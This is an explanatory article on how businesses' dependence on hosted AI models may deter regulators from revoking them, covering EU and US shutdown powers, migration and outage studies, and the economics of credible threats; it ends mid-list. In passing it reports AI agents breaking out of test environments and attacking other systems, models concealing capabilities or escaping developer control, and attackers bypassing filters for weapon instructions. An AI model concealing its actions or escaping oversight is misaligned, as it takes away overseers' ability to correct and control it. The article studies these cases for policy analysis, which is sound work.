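# Downstream dependence as a barrier to revoking widely used AI models

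## What revoking or suspending an AI model involves

Downstream dependence is the loss that businesses and their customers would suffer if they could no longer use a particular AI model, given the substitutes they could put in place in time. It matters in AI regulation because an authority with the legal power to take a model out of service may hesitate to use it, knowing that thousands of products would stop working the same day. The European Union has had such a power over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2026, and American legislators are considering several more. The damage from a withdrawal would depend first on who runs the model and how other companies' products access it.

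### From the developer to the end customer

Suppose an insurer buys software that drafts replies to claims letters using a language model on a remote server. When a letter arrives, the software combines it with the policy and some standing instructions to make a prompt. It sends the prompt to the server over the internet, along with the name of a model and a secret key that identifies the software vendor's account. The server runs the model and sends text back. The software and server communicate through an application programming interface, or API. A model that customers reach this way, on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, is a hosted model. Whoever controls the servers can stop them from answering requests for the model. The vendor's next request then returns an error, and the insurer's staff go back to writing letters themselves unless the vendor has prepared a substitute.

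The developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is at the top of this chain. It trains the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A cloud host supplies the computers and often sells its own customers access to the model. The software vendor comes next, followed by the end customer, here the insurer. Both are dependent firms, since their products or operations call a model that neither controls.

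A developer deals directly with the customers who pay it and may know little about who uses the applications they build. In *Deployment corrections*, a report on how developers should respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out that paying users are fairly easy to identify, but that identifying the users of downstream applications may require identity checks and data-sharing between companies. A regulator that asked a developer what a shutdown would break might therefore get little more than a list of accounts. They also warn that partner companies may hold copies of the weights, and that the companies supplying the computing power may have their own leverage over a shutdown. An order addressed only to the developer could leave the model running on a partner's servers if the developer's contracts don't allow it to demand a shutdown.

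### Revocation, suspension and retirement

Revocation is a public authority's lasting withdrawal of permission to offer a model. Suspension is a temporary withdrawal that ends when the developer meets a condition or the authority lifts the order. The US government's June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 amounted to a suspension. Retirement is a developer's own decision to stop serving a model, often because it has a newer one to sell.

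If the insurer gets no warning, its first hour is the same in all three cases, but the sensible response differs. A firm that expects the service back within days can wait, while a firm that has lost it for good has to rebuild on another model. If the length of a suspension is unknown, the firm cannot tell whether to wait or rebuild.

None of the three can remove an open-weight model from use, because anyone can download its parameters and run them. The developer has no connection to these copies and can't switch them off. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposals because the restrictions they discuss would be "largely unenforceable" for them. An authority could still forbid further distribution, forbid companies in its territory to use the model, or order a cloud company that serves it to stop. However, a firm that runs its own copy would be able to keep using it. This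 protects the firm from a sudden loss of service, but it also means that an authority may have no effective way to withdraw a dangerous open-weight model.

### A dangerous model or an unfit developer

An authority might want to take a model out of service because it is dangerous, for example because it may give useful help to someone making a biological weapon or act against its operators' instructions. The weights are then dangerous no matter who runs them, so the service has to stop. Firms that depend on it need a different model or a way to work without one.

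The authority might instead object to the developer. A company could falsify its safety reports, or persistently ignore its legal duties, while its model behaves no worse than its competitors' models. The authority could then revoke the developer's permission while somebody else, in principle, kept the model running for the firms that depend on it. A cloud host that already serves the model could take over the accounts under supervision, and the insurer in the example might notice only a different name on the invoice.

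Real cases may be harder to classify. If a model is dangerous because its developer will not fix weak safeguards, a more careful operator could perhaps run the same weights safely, but someone would have to establish that before the handover, and in an emergency there may not be time. Still, an authority that always treats the model itself as the danger will sometimes impose avoidable costs on dependent firms.

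### Measures short of shutdown

Full withdrawal is the last of several options. O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions that a developer can place on a model after release "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups. The right-hand column below lists effects that they do not spell out but that follow from how each restriction works.

| Group | Examples | Likely effect on a dependent firm |
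|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Blocking particular individuals or groups; serving only an approved list | None for firms the developer still serves, total loss for the others |
| Limits on frequency of access | Caps on prompts, on end users or on the number of applications built on the model | Slower or rationed service |
| Restrictions on capabilities or features | Filtering outputs; reducing how much text the model can take in at once; preventing customers from fine-tuning it (training it further for their own purposes) | The product runs but loses some functions |
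| Restrictions on uses | Banning high-stakes applications; cutting the model off from other software tools | Severe for firms in the banned uses, slight elsewhere |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market; powering off the servers; destroying the model; barring its return until an independent review approves it | Every request fails |

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company discovers that criminals and political operatives are running swarms of agents on its model. It cuts the number of prompts per hour for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. Most dependent firms get worse service for several months.

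The approved list does not always work. In a second scenario, attackers learn to bypass a model's filters and extract instructions for making airborne rabies. The company decides against leaving approved customers connected because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and keep using the model. It removes the model for everyone and moves safety-critical customers to less capable systems or human operators. The milder measures are useful only where the developer can separate safe use from dangerous use and keep them separate.

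O'Brien and colleagues designed the range of measures partly to address dependence. They argue that restricting a model may be difficult in practice because downstream users come to rely on what it can do, and that the difficulty grows as more users adopt the model and put it to more sensitive uses. They also expect pressure against restrictions from customers and shareholders, and "possibly from regulators". Shutdown is the measure most likely to break customers' applications, and it may send those customers to a competitor. In some industries it could cause deaths or serious economic harm. A developer that foresees these consequences has a reason to delay or to choose a weaker measure than the danger warrants.

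This argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it. The paper's examples of actual shutdowns are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot withdrawn after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Galactica, a Meta model withdrawn after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough to acquire significant dependents. The two cases show that companies will readily withdraw a model when hardly anyone has built on it, but not what they do when many people have. The paper is also about developers restricting their own models. A public authority does not lose revenue when customers leave, so its reasons for holding back would have to be somewhat different.

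### Powers in force in December 2026

Two of the powers below are law, and the rest are bills or proposals. Neither Article 93 of the EU AI Act nor the main House bill requires weighing the harm to dependent firms before ordering a shutdown, and the available accounts of the other measures mention no such requirement. The House bill comes closest to such a requirement in its rulemaking provisions.

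Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) comply with its obligations, mitigate a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 93* page. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

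The word "request" understates the power. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes withdrawal as the most extreme measure in a sequence that begins with demands for documents and continues with evaluations of the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

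Article 93 does not mention the model's users, a notice period or continuity of service. The words "necessary and appropriate" allow the Commission to consider disruption, and a provider contesting a withdrawal would presumably argue that EU law's general principle of proportionality requires the Commission to do so. But the article provides no method for measuring that harm and does not require the Commission to reduce it. Binding commitments look easier than withdrawal if the Commission is worried about dependent firms, because the model stays available while the provider changes how the model is run.

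The article also seems to allow withdrawal both when a provider neglects its duties (the first limb) and when a model creates systemic risk (the second), because it sets no separate ground for withdrawal. However, it provides no procedure for transferring an unfit provider's model to another operator. EU financial supervisors have a narrower power to make banks suspend their use of a technology supplier.

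The American power already in force is export control, which restricts who may receive a technology. It can take a hosted model out of service indirectly, because a developer that cannot tell foreign users from domestic ones has to cut off everybody, as Anthropic did in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) does not give the legal test that the Commerce Department applied or describe any arrangement for dependent firms. It also leaves unclear whether the department had to consider those firms.

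### Bills and proposals in the United States

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives bill H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July, and it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, if the company offering the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The definition also includes companies operating a system that incorporates such technology, so a very large software vendor could apparently be covered along with the developer whose model it uses.

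The bill treats dependence differently in its two main parts. Under the first, the Department of Homeland Security would make rules requiring companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users' access to it or shut it down. The department must consider a graduated set of measures when writing these rules, including "transitioning an operation dependent on such technology to a backup system" or to an earlier version. It must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. This is the only published shutdown power discussed here that refers to dependent operations. The duty is weak, however, because the department could consider backup systems, reject them and still comply.

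Under the second part, the department may issue an emergency order once it determines that a covered incident has occurred. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident" and can go up to and including shutdown. Covered incidents include a loss of control over the model, the model's concealment of its capabilities or actions, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The proportionality standard does not take into account the damage done by stopping the model. The actions listed for emergency orders also do not include moving to a backup system, although the list is not exhaustive.

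Companies under an order would have to notify operators and users and describe how the order might affect them. They would have to do this as soon as practicable after the order, with no minimum warning. The companies would have 48 hours to petition the department and 60 days to seek review by a federal appeals court. The petition would not pause the order, and it would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The bill gives dependent firms no equivalent way to challenge an order. It also sets no end date for an order and no condition for lifting one, so an emergency order could turn out to be a suspension or, if it is never lifted, a revocation. The company must preserve the model's weights, so the service could possibly be restored later. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

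Another U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a developer's risk mitigation as acceptable when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Those benefits could presumably include the benefits to dependent firms. However, the definition is a standard for outside assessments of the largest developers, not for an authority weighing a shutdown.

Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, relays a report that negotiators on the Senate draft want the government to be able to block the release of models judged unsafe, and companies to be able to challenge the decision in federal court. The extent of the power was still under discussion, and no text had been published by 14 September. If the final version covers only release, dependence would matter much less, because no firms depend on a model that has never been on sale.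 However, the authority would also have no way to respond to dangers that appear after release.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to get a court order to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could seek one, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

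The summary mentions no provision for continuity. A hearing would at least let someone present evidence of disruption, since American judges commonly consider hardship and the public interest when deciding whether to grant an injunction. The test in the draft would determine how far they could do so here. The high threshold and the hearing would also slow the government down, and the bill would regulate the company proposing them.

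California's recommendations are also a proposal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have made the largest developers build a kill switch, then signed a law in 2025 that requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says he returned to the idea in September, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. He presented the resulting recommendations on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

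Under the recommendations, state officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that the order would take effect at once, pending judicial review, and that the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so the case for intervention would rest on the developer's conduct as well as the model's danger. A developer that has already refused may also refuse the order, and the state might then have to turn to the cloud host.

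The proposal would require the state to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and to rescind the order once the imminent danger has passed. The state could therefore suspend a model but not revoke it, in the terms used above. Dependent firms would benefit whenever capping requests or blocking certain users was enough. If only a full shutdown would remove the threat, the state could order one regardless of how many firms depended on the model, and neither outlet reports any duty to arrange a substitute. California does not yet have this power, and legislators could not introduce a bill to create it until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

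## How businesses come to depend on one model

### Dependence, popularity and habit

The damage from withdrawing a model depends on more than its number of users. For each dependent firm, it depends mostly on the firm's daily loss without the model and on its substitution time, the time it needs to restore acceptable service by other means. Multiplying the two gives a rough figure for the loss from the interruption. The firm also bears the cost of switching and any lasting loss if the substitute is worse. Downstream dependence on the model is the total damage to all dependent firms and their customers.

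Withdrawing a model with few users can cause a larger loss than withdrawing one with many, as two invented cases show. In the first, a writing assistant used by a million people disappears, and each of them loses €2 worth of time finding another within the hour, for a total of €2 million. In the second, forty hospitals lose a model that sorts incoming scans by urgency. Each hospital loses €50,000 a day on extra staff and delayed appointments during the 60 days it needs to test and install a replacement. The total is €120 million, sixty times the loss in the first case, before counting any harm to patients.

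Market share is a poor guide to dependence. A company could sell most of the world's access to language models and create little dependence if its customers' software could send the same requests to a competitor. Habit is harder to separate from dependence. People may use one model every day because they know it, and complain loudly when it is withdrawn, yet be doing the same work on another model by the afternoon. Their complaints would give a regulator very little evidence of how long it takes to replace the model.

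A firm's options also depend on the scope of the withdrawal. If an authority removes one model but leaves the developer's other models on sale, most firms can switch to a closely related model using the same account and interface. If the authority bars the developer altogether, they have to switch to another company.

### What makes a model slow to replace

Nearly every product built on a language model contains prompts tuned by trial and error to suit one model. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe what happened to such prompts at their own company, Tursio, which sells software that turns business users' questions into database queries. Each question triggers an average of 33 language model calls. Tursio built the product on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k, where its prompts passed every test. When the team ran the same prompts on newer OpenAI models, 98% of the tests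 passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented column names and left out instructions to sort or group the results. GPT-4.5-preview also inserted remarks that Tursio's software could not interpret. After the team rewrote the prompts to state rules that had been implicit, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

A 2% failure rate may still be unacceptable in a tool people use to check business figures. Tursio had developed its prompts on GPT-4-32k, so that model was likely to score best. The comparison covers only one developer's models, and the percentages measure how much broke rather than how long the repairs took.

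Agents and tool connections add to the work of replacing a model. An agent carries out a task in several steps and calls other software, such as a calendar or a payment system. The replacement model has to pick the right tool and fill in its inputs correctly at each step, and an early mistake can ruin every later step. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured how much code developers changed when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. It used data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in the form of commits, which are recorded changes to a software project.

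| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Uses agents or tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model to use | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Revoking a model most affects firms that have fine-tuned it, because fine-tuning changes the weights of that particular model. Such a firm loses its customised version and has to repeat the training on a new model. It may still have its training data, but it must check the new version from the beginning.

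The differences between the lower three rows are less certain than they look. Among the migrations that two researchers confirmed by hand, the three more complex types had medians of 224 to 411 added lines, while the median for prompt-only applications remained seven. Lines of code are also an imperfect measure of how long a migration takes. An AI coding assistant was listed as co-author on 43% of the commits that Kim matched to a retirement, and these assistants can write several hundred lines quickly, unless they run on the retired model. Testing the new code may well take longer than writing it.

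Stored histories tie a firm to an account more than to a model. In 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology company, after its automated systems flagged a possible breach of its usage policy. Business Today reports that Anthropic restored access after more than 15 hours and called the suspension a false positive. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, wrote that the company's integrations, saved skills and conversation histories were lost or at best on indefinite hold. Other companies' models remained available, but switching to them would not have restored those records. Molina concluded that a company should not rely on one provider. He also described the drawbacks of using two, including training staff on both and maintaining more complicated integrations. The evidence comes from his own posts and includes no figure for lost revenue. The suspension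 was also too short to show how long Belo would have needed to rebuild.

Staff may lose the skills they need to work without a model. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea to do without language models for four working days, keep a diary and then give an interview. Participants put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long the work would take. One undergraduate said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Six of the ten were students, and the researchers selected people who scored high on a dependency scale, so the study cannot show how common such difficulties are.

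The participants also gave up every language model at once. A worker who loses only one can usually move to another, and one participant already switched between ChatGPT and Grok, a competing chatbot, rather than ask a colleague. If only one model were withdrawn, lost skills would matter most where the firm had no substitute ready and had to go back to manual work, for example if the insurer's staff returned to writing claims letters themselves.

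When a product needs safety approval, a business that replaces the model inside it may need a new approval before it can use the replacement. In the United States, the manufacturer of a cleared medical device generally has to seek clearance again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the regulator agreed to that kind of change in advance. Replacing the model in a diagnostic tool could well be such a change. Military users may also have to recertify their systems. Approval might take months even if the programming takes days, and hiring more programmers would not shorten that wait.

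A firm may not know that it depends on the model. An insurer that buys letter-drafting software has little reason to ask which model writes the letters, and its vendor may have bought that component from someone else. Two vendors that the insurer regards as alternatives may use the same model, so revoking that model would disable both. Warnings may not reach the people who need them either. Kim found developers who learned that a model was gone only when their requests returned errors, and points out that a provider's notice may go to a contractor who opened the account.

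### How applications break when a model is gone

Kim found that most developers replaced a retired model only after its provider had switched it off. The search of GitHub returned 22,555 commits from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down. Two researchers checked a sample of 300 and judged that only 62% were real migrations; the others included updates to lists of models and unrelated changes. After adjusting for those errors, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of migrations after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval, 79% to 84%).

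Only 9% of the late changes came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. The two researchers classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a product in use. Another 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% were tidying up. Kim's inference that a retired model typically leaves an application broken for weeks therefore goes further than the evidence. Some of the applications were probably idle, and others may have stopped calling the old model before anyone removed its name from the code. However, the search could not find projects whose owners gave up when the model disappeared.

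Some failures were easy to see because every request returned an error and the feature stopped working. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the software caught the error and showed the user something that looked like a normal result. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A firm with a silent failure like this may not start looking for a substitute for weeks, while the errors reach its customers. An authority that asked firms to report interruptions would also miss these cases.

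Most of the repairs were small. The typical prompt-only application needed six new lines. In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit the program itself, usually because they had written the model's name directly into it. The small size of the repairs suggests that much of the delay came from people who had not noticed the retirement or had not got round to dealing with it. A government order against a well-known model would make the news, so active businesses would probably notice it sooner than a routine retirement. Late migrations were much rarer in the one case where OpenAI gave a year's firm notice.

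Repairs after a revocation could be harder, though. Among the 2,236 migrations whose commit messages named a destination, around 70% stayed with the provider that had retired the model, usually moving to its recommended successor. Only 8% went to a different provider. If an authority barred the developer, or the successor shared the same dangerous behaviour, firms would lose that easy option. Kim's data may therefore overstate how long firms would take to react to a revocation and understate the work they would need to do.

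Experience and preparation did little to prevent late migrations. In the 85 projects that went through more than one model retirement, 73% of first migrations were late, as were 73% of subsequent ones, although the later repairs came sooner. Only 3% of migrations were in applications that already used an abstraction layer, software that lets a product call different models through a common interface. Those applications were about as likely as the others to migrate late.

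This evidence comes from public code, much of it presumably written by hobbyists. Popular projects were no quicker than obscure ones, but a project can be popular on GitHub without having paying customers. A payments company with engineers on call at night should be quicker, but Kim's sample cannot show by how much.

### The Italian ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered the company to limit its processing of personal data there. The service returned on 28 April. Economists have studied the ban because it came without warning and affected only one country, which let them compare Italians with similar people elsewhere.

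*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) is best known for reporting that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. The study tracked more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. The fall was in the likelihood of publishing a release, a packaged version of a program, among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a given day, and the paper's broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

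The same two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on either side of the ban. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Italian users did become less likely to close issues (bug reports and requests for changes), with the daily probability falling by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more work, and project owners accepted a larger share of it. ChatGPT may have been giving these programmers faulty code that they could not easily recognise, or it may have been distracting them. The 50% figure should no longer be used as evidence of how a ban affects output.

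Four days may be too short to see much of an effect. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it ended. It estimates that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed contributions, by 6.4%. Programmers also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often. Novices lost the most productivity, which contradicts the earlier finding that they briefly gained. The longer period seems more informative about work that takes weeks to complete, but it also gives unrelated differences between the countries more time to affect the comparison. The two studies suggest that the ban had little effect in the first few days and a moderate one over a month.

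Investors appeared to react much more strongly. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), compared Italian companies with similar listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed by around 9% during the ban, and the effect was stronger for small and young companies. The researchers found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole.

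The 9% fall in firm value does not measure what four weeks without ChatGPT cost the exposed firms. Exposure mainly measured whether ChatGPT could do or improve the tasks in a firm's industry, so a firm could count as highly exposed without using it. Share prices also reflect expectations about many future years. The exposed firms did not recover noticeably in the two months after access returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have lost confidence because of uncertainty about future regulation. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), does not mention the fall in firm value. It reports results on trading and financial analysts, including that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate.

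More basically, Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban tells us little about downstream dependence because it cut people off from a website. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. Many people could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Italian searches for such services. Few firms had built products on these models by then. An order that cut off other companies' software from OpenAI's models would have had very different effects, and the difference would be greater today.

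### Evidence from outages

Unplanned outages remove the service for everyone at once, but seldom for long. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied US share trading during eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% relative to its average, as Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The fall began about half an hour into an outage and was larger for companies with news that day and among professional investors. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found that share prices absorbed new information more slowly during ChatGPT outages.

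These results are good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT in their work by 2023, but weaker evidence that they depended on it. A trader who expects the service back within two hours may sensibly postpone a purchase, even if she could switch to another model the next day.

Interruptions have become more frequent by one count. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million reports that users in the United States submitted to the outage-tracking site Downdetector between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption when a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

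Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 major disruptions in the first quarter of 2026, and the other three services, including ChatGPT, had 12 between them. The method may exaggerate Claude's problems. Claude had fewer users in early 2025 and hardly anyone reported trouble with it, which lowers its median for the whole period. As its use grew, a moderately bad day could exceed the threshold more easily. ChatGPT had only two major disruptions that quarter by this measure, although it accounted for four of the five days with the most reports for any AI service, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025.

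The data show that some disruptions had causes outside the AI companies. Ookla cites failures at two cloud providers, Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025 and Microsoft Azure on 29 October, as examples of how a fault in shared infrastructure can reach AI users. Two models from competing developers may be poor substitutes for each other if both run on the same cloud. The data do not cover how long the disruptions lasted, which businesses they affected or what those businesses did instead.

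### What a regulator would need to count

A regulator deciding whether it could withdraw a model would first need to know what people use it for. It would have to distinguish ordinary uses from critical functions, which are services whose sudden loss would harm people or firms beyond the provider's own customers. The developer's list of accounts would not show this, since a large bank on the list may use the model only to summarise meetings.

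The EU AI Act already uses user counts for a different purpose, which is to help decide whether a model poses systemic risk. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This threshold measures popularity, so ten thousand marketing agencies would meet it and the forty hospitals in the earlier example would not.

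Substitution time is harder to establish because firms may not know their own. They also have reason to overstate it if they want their supplier left alone, or to understate it if they sell themselves as reliable. Kim found that neither an abstraction layer nor earlier experience made developers more punctual, so neither should be accepted as proof of readiness. A timed test on a substitute model would be better evidence, particularly if it covered the firm's real prompts, tools and approvals. For critical functions, the regulator would also need to know how long the firm could do the work by hand and whether its customers could go elsewhere in the meantime.

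Businesses can also come to depend on one model through shared suppliers. If 50 hospitals buy from five vendors and all five use the same model, a survey of the hospitals might give the false impression that they have a healthy choice of suppliers. The regulator would have to trace each critical product through its vendors to the model and the cloud host, and check whether the substitutes could take on many new customers at once. A hospital's estimate that it could switch in 60 days may hold only if the other 49 are not asking the same vendor for help in the same week.

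The available studies cover parts of this picture, mostly for programmers and investors, and none of those described above adds up the losses by function for any one model. The share of firms that use more than one model is also uncertain, because the commonly quoted figure comes from an investor. Kim's data provide independent but indirect evidence. About 16% of the migrations that named a destination added a second provider alongside the first. That figure describes public software projects at the moment of a retirement, so it can't be assumed to hold for businesses in general. A firm that uses several models may still have no substitute ready for any of them, for example if it writes its code with one and answers its customers with another.

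## Why dependence can make a threat to revoke empty

A threat to revoke a model is credible if the authority would still find revocation worth carrying out when the moment came. The argument that dependence makes the threat empty has four steps:

1. The more businesses use a model, the more its withdrawal costs them and their customers.
2. The authority weighs that cost when it decides whether to withdraw the model.
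3. Developers and customers foresee that it will.
4. The developer of a widely used model therefore has less reason to comply with the rules, and its customers have less reason to prepare for losing it.

Customers who have not prepared for a model's withdrawal take longer to replace it, which makes the withdrawal more disruptive and the authority more reluctant to order it. Each step of this argument needs some qualification, and the conclusion seems to hold better for customers than for developers.

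### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 10,000 firms depend on one hosted model. If an authority withdraws it without warning, each firm loses $20,000 a day for the ten days it needs to replace the model, and the losses total $2 billion. If every firm has already chosen and tested a substitute, each loses $20,000 for only one day, and the losses total $200 million.

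The authority then discovers a fault in the model that it expects to cause another $500 million of harm if the model stays in service. An authority that wants to minimize total losses would decide as follows.

| Firms with a tested substitute | Cost of withdrawing the model | Expected harm if it stays | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $500 million | Leave it in service |
| 5,000 | $1.1 billion | $500 million | Leave it in service |
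| 8,500 | $470 million | $500 million | Withdraw it |
| 10,000 | $200 million | $500 million | Withdraw it |

Each firm that prepares reduces the cost of withdrawal by $180,000, and the authority would choose to revoke once about five firms in six have prepared. Its legal power is the same in every row. The developer faces a real threat only if most of its customers could manage without the model, which gives the developer a reason, beyond the ordinary commercial one, to discourage them from preparing.

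### Why an announcement is not enough

The authority could announce that it will withdraw any dangerous model, whatever the cost to dependent firms. If the firms believed this, they would prepare, and withdrawal would be cheap. But if they did not prepare and a fault appeared, the authority could keep its promise only by imposing $2 billion of losses to prevent $500 million of harm. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

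*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem using the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. If people were sure that the government would never build the dams and levees, they would live elsewhere. But they expect the government to protect them once enough of them have moved in, so they build houses there, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

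In their two-period model, people make a choice in the first period that depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. In the second period, the government treats that choice as settled and picks the best policy from there, ignoring how the expected policy influenced the choice. This produces the best overall result only if the later policy has no effect on the first choice, or if that choice has no effect on welfare. Neither is likely for AI models, because the prospect of withdrawal affects whether firms prepare, and their preparation determines how much harm withdrawal does.

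Even firm, far-sighted officials can face this problem. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker takes the whole future into account. The problem arises because nothing makes future policymakers consider how expectations of their decisions affect what people do today.

The model requires people to have some foresight about policy, but not complete foresight. AI developers, with their lawyers and lobbyists, presumably have enough. Many of their customers may not, since the late migrations Kim found look more like inattention than a calculated bet on a lenient regulator. If customers fail to prepare because they have never thought about withdrawal, a more credible threat would not help until they heard about it.

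### Harm also grows with use

A model can do more damage when more people use it, so the harm from leaving it in service may grow along with the cost of withdrawing it. If 20,000 firms used the model in the example and its fault did twice as much harm, the authority would be comparing $4 billion with $1 billion and would reach the same decision. Wider use weakens the threat only if the cost of withdrawal rises faster than the harm.

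Wider use can increase both the danger from a model and the disruption from withdrawing it, and which rises faster depends on the type of danger. If a model gives bad medical advice in one conversation out of a thousand, the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of conversations. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one malicious user is enough. Another thousand insurers and law firms building on that model would make withdrawing it much more disruptive but add very little to the danger.

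However, the harm from a biological weapon could be far larger than any plausible business loss, in which case the authority should withdraw the model no matter how many firms depend on it. In the example, it would withdraw the model if the expected harm were above $2 billion and leave it in use if the harm were below $200 million. The firms' preparations affect the decision only when the expected harm falls between those two figures. Dependence is therefore most likely to protect models whose dangers are serious but not catastrophic.

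In practice the authority may also lean towards inaction because the losses from withdrawal are more visible than the harm it prevents. Firms feel the losses at once, can put a figure on them and can complain to their legislators. The harm prevented is usually uncertain, and the people who would have suffered it never learn that they were spared.

### Laws that bind the authority

Governments sometimes solve problems of this kind. Letting everyone copy an existing invention would be efficient, but few people would invest in inventing if they expected that, so the law grants patents for a fixed term. Kydland and Prescott point out that hardly anyone would seriously propose waiting until each invention exists to decide whether to protect it. A legislature could similarly require an authority to withdraw any model that crosses a defined threshold of danger. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*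 explains that a rule can set different responses for different circumstances, provided it does so in advance.

A patent owner will go to court to defend the patent. But the people a withdrawal protects are scattered and mostly unaware of the risk, so a rule requiring withdrawal would probably need to give somebody the right to sue an authority that failed to act. The legislature could also amend the rule when first faced with a $2 billion cost.

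American banking law can require a regulator to begin proceedings to end a bank's right to operate, but it leaves the final decision to the regulator. Under 12 U.S.C. 93(d), if a court convicts a national bank under either of two federal money-laundering statutes, the Attorney General must notify the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who charters national banks. The Comptroller must then notify the bank of an intention to end its right to operate and schedule a hearing.

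The Comptroller has to consider five factors before deciding whether the bank forfeits its charter. Four concern blame and reform:

- whether directors or senior executives knew of the offence or took part in it
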